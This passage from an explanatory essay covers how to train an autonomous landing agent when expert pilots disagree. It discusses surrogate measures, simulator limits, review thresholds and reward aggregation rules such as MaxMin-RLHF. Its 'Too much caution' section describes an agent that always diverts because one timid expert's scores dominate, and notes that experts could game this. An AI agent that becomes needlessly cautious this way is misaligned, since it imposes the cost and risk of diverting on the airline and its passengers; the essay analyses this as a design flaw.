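where p₁ and p₂ are the two overrun rates. To distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000, an engineer would need about 235,000 landings by each method, with about 24 overruns expected in one group and 47 in the other. If both rates were ten times smaller, the number of landings would be ten times larger.

### Surrogates and simulators

A surrogate measure stands in for the harm itself and is easier to observe. For landings, an obvious choice is the length of runway left after the aircraft stops, because it can be measured on every flight. If that length has a standard deviation of 150 meters and one method leaves 100 meters less on average, about 36 landings by each method would be enough to detect the difference.

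The surrogate has to be close to the harm in question. Barnett and Wang (2000), in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*, found that counts of nonfatal incidents were a poor guide to death risk on major US airlines. Between 1990 and early 1996, airlines with more of these incidents had slightly lower death risks (a correlation of −0.10), and the correlation for serious nonfatal accidents was −0.34. With so few airlines and fatal accidents, these negative correlations may be chance, and airlines that report incidents diligently may look worse than they are. Still, the correlations give no reason to use incident counts to rank airlines by safety.

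Fatal accidents are also too rare to rank the airlines by safety. The largest US airlines had only 15 in 44.7 million domestic flights from 1987 to 1996. USAir's passengers faced about five times the risk of passengers on the other airlines, but Barnett and Wang calculated an 11% probability that chance alone would give some airline so large a share. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of the other airlines' risk.

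A surrogate measure can predict an outcome well and still miss about half the cases. Airlines call an approach stable if it meets set criteria for factors such as speed and descent. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) says that about 4% of approaches are unstable. A presentation on the same project, *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, reports that 48% of runway excursions, where an aircraft leaves the side or end of the runway, follow unstable approaches. Together, these figures imply that an unstable approach is about 22 times as likely as a stable one to end in an excursion. Yet an agent that flew only stable approaches would still face the hazards behind the other 52% of excursions.

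The recording may leave out actions that matter for safety. In 15% of van Es's overruns, the crew used the brakes, reverse thrust or wing panels late or not at all, which annotators cannot judge from clips that end at touchdown. An agent trained to leave as much runway as possible could also aim so close to the start of the runway that it sometimes lands short.

Simulators have a similar limit. Van Es considers them very good at reproducing flight but poor at reproducing forces on the ground, so they can show where an aircraft will touch down more reliably than whether it will stop. In the calculation for the short wet runway, the compromise landing touches down 250 meters long and stops less than 30 meters from the end. If the real aircraft needed 2% more distance than the simulator assumed, it would run off the runway. The engineer should therefore repeat the simulation with worse tire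 grip, late braking and a tailwind.

### When a review pays for itself

An engineer can rarely get conclusive evidence about every disagreement, and has to decide which ones to investigate. Suppose that overlooking a hazard costs 99 times as much as a needless review, and that p is now the probability that a disagreement is safety-relevant. Skipping the review has an expected cost of 99 × p, and carrying it out has an expected cost of 1 − p if we count only needless reviews as a cost. Review is the cheaper choice when

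99 × p > 1 − p

which means when p is above 1%. This assumes that a review always finds the hazard. If it finds only half of them, the threshold rises to about 2%.

The ratio won't always be 99, because it depends on how many landings the habit affects. Suppose an overrun costs $10 million and a habit adds a one-in-a-million chance of one per landing. Over 10,000 landings, the habit costs $100,000 on average, or 100 times the price of a $1,000 review. Over a million landings, it costs 10,000 times the price of the review, and the threshold drops to 0.01%, so almost every disagreement would qualify for review. An engineer with too few reviewers should start with the disagreements where the probability of a hazard multiplied by its cost is highest.

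Nobody can judge by eye whether p is 0.5% or 2%, but an engineer can audit the sorting, for example by drawing 300 disagreements at random from those classed as stylistic and investigating each one fully. If none turns out to be safety-relevant, the rule for clean records gives an upper limit of 3/300, or 1%, on the error rate. If one does, the limit rises to about 1.6%. The audit depends on the investigators' judgment, and they could share the annotators' blind spots.

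### Choosing a landing in the meantime

The agent may have to land before anyone finishes the investigation. Suppose the pilots' fitted scores for the short wet runway are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Landing | Pilot A | Pilot B |
|---|---|---|
| Firm, on the aim point | 2 | 9 |
| Smoother, 250 m long | 7 | 5 |
| Very smooth, 500 m long | 9 | 0 |

An engineer could choose the landing with the highest average score, or use worst-group training, as in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), to raise the score of whichever group is worst off. A third option is to maximize a low quantile of the experts' scores, such as the 25th percentile. The first-percentile rule in distributional preference learning is a stricter version.

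| Rule | One pilot like A, one like B | Nine like A, one like B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 250 m long | 500 m long |
| Worst-off group | 250 m long | 250 m long |
| Lowest quarter | 250 m long | 500 m long |

Worst-group training stops the majority from outvoting B, but the lowest-quarter rule doesn't, because B is only a tenth of the group. None of the rules picks the firm landing, which is the only landing that leaves a useful margin (about 280 meters). The rules treat A's dislike of a jolt and B's fear of an overrun as the same kind of loss.

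In one experiment in *MaxMin-RLHF*, a language model satisfied both a majority and a minority preference by giving answers that were positive in tone and short. Those two aims are compatible, but no landing on the wet runway has both the smoothness A wants and the distance B wants.

Worst-group training also depends on where zero falls on each group's scale. Comparisons determine only the differences between a pilot's scores, so subtracting 5 from all of B's scores would not change any predicted judgment. But B's scores would then be 4, 0 and −5, and the rule would choose the firm landing. The engineer could set every pilot's score for the same ordinary landing to zero, but the result would depend on which landing the engineer chose.

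### Too much caution

Protecting the worst-off expert can let the most timid one decide the outcome. Suppose pilot F distrusts all wet runways and gives the three landings 2, 1 and 0, but gives diverting to another airport a 6. Pilots A and B give the diversion 3 and 4. The diversion's lowest score is then 3, while the firm landing's is 2, so the agent always diverts. An expert who wanted more influence could get the same result by exaggerating their scores.

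Diverting uses fuel and may take the aircraft into worse weather. Breaking off a landing to try again, called a go-around, is also "not without risk," according to the Flight Safety Foundation's page on the *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*. The Foundation wants those risks understood before pilots do more go-arounds. Crews currently go around after only about 3% of unstable approaches, so a rule that required it every time would multiply such go-arounds by about 33. That may well be safer overall, but an engineer would have to compare how many runway excursions the rule would prevent with how many accidents the extra go-arounds would cause.

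The engineer should also estimate the expected harm of any cautious option, such as stopping a car or postponing an operation, in the same way as for bolder ones. A low quantile of simulated results is not enough, because two landing methods can have the same 1% quantile even if only one of them leads to an overrun once in 10,000 flights.

### Keeping options, asking again and calling a panel

When the evidence shows that several behaviors are about equally safe, the agent can keep them all and carry out one at a time. On the long dry runway, it could learn both A's landing and B's and let the airline choose. On the short wet one, the landing-distance calculation rules out A's, leaving only B's. Keeping the behaviors separate avoids blending them, but somebody must first establish which ones are safe.

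Asking another question is often the easiest next step, especially if an expert may have missed something. In *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs*, Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues (2026) showed 21 people pairs of driving paths on a simplified overhead map. All 21 rejected a path that hit a car and 20 rejected one that hit a pedestrian, but 7 of 20 chose a path that hit a cyclist. Pohl and colleagues think the cyclist was probably hard to see.

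A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those votes separately for each pair would put a gap of 3.0 between the two paths in the pedestrian pair and only 0.6 in the cyclist pair. The reward would penalize hitting a cyclist only lightly because the picture was poor. A computer can check for the collision without annotators, and the researchers' program did this by testing whether the car's outline overlapped the cyclist's.

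For the landings, the engineer could show both pilots the runway report and the distance calculation, then ask which landing is more dangerous. If the pilots turn out to differ only in risk tolerance, asking them more questions won't settle how much risk passengers should bear.

A panel is the most expensive option and makes sense when the stakes are high and the records don't settle the matter. For the wet runway, it should include pilots from both kinds of airport and somebody who can calculate stopping distances. Members should write down their judgments before they talk, so that the engineer can see whether they changed their minds during the discussion because of evidence or out of deference. The panel should be free to leave a question unresolved.

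In that case, the agent still needs a provisional rule. On the short wet runway, it could land firmly on the aim point if the calculated landing distance plus its safety margin fits the runway, and otherwise divert. The airline would record the runway left after every landing, and the panel would reopen the question if less was left than the calculation predicted.
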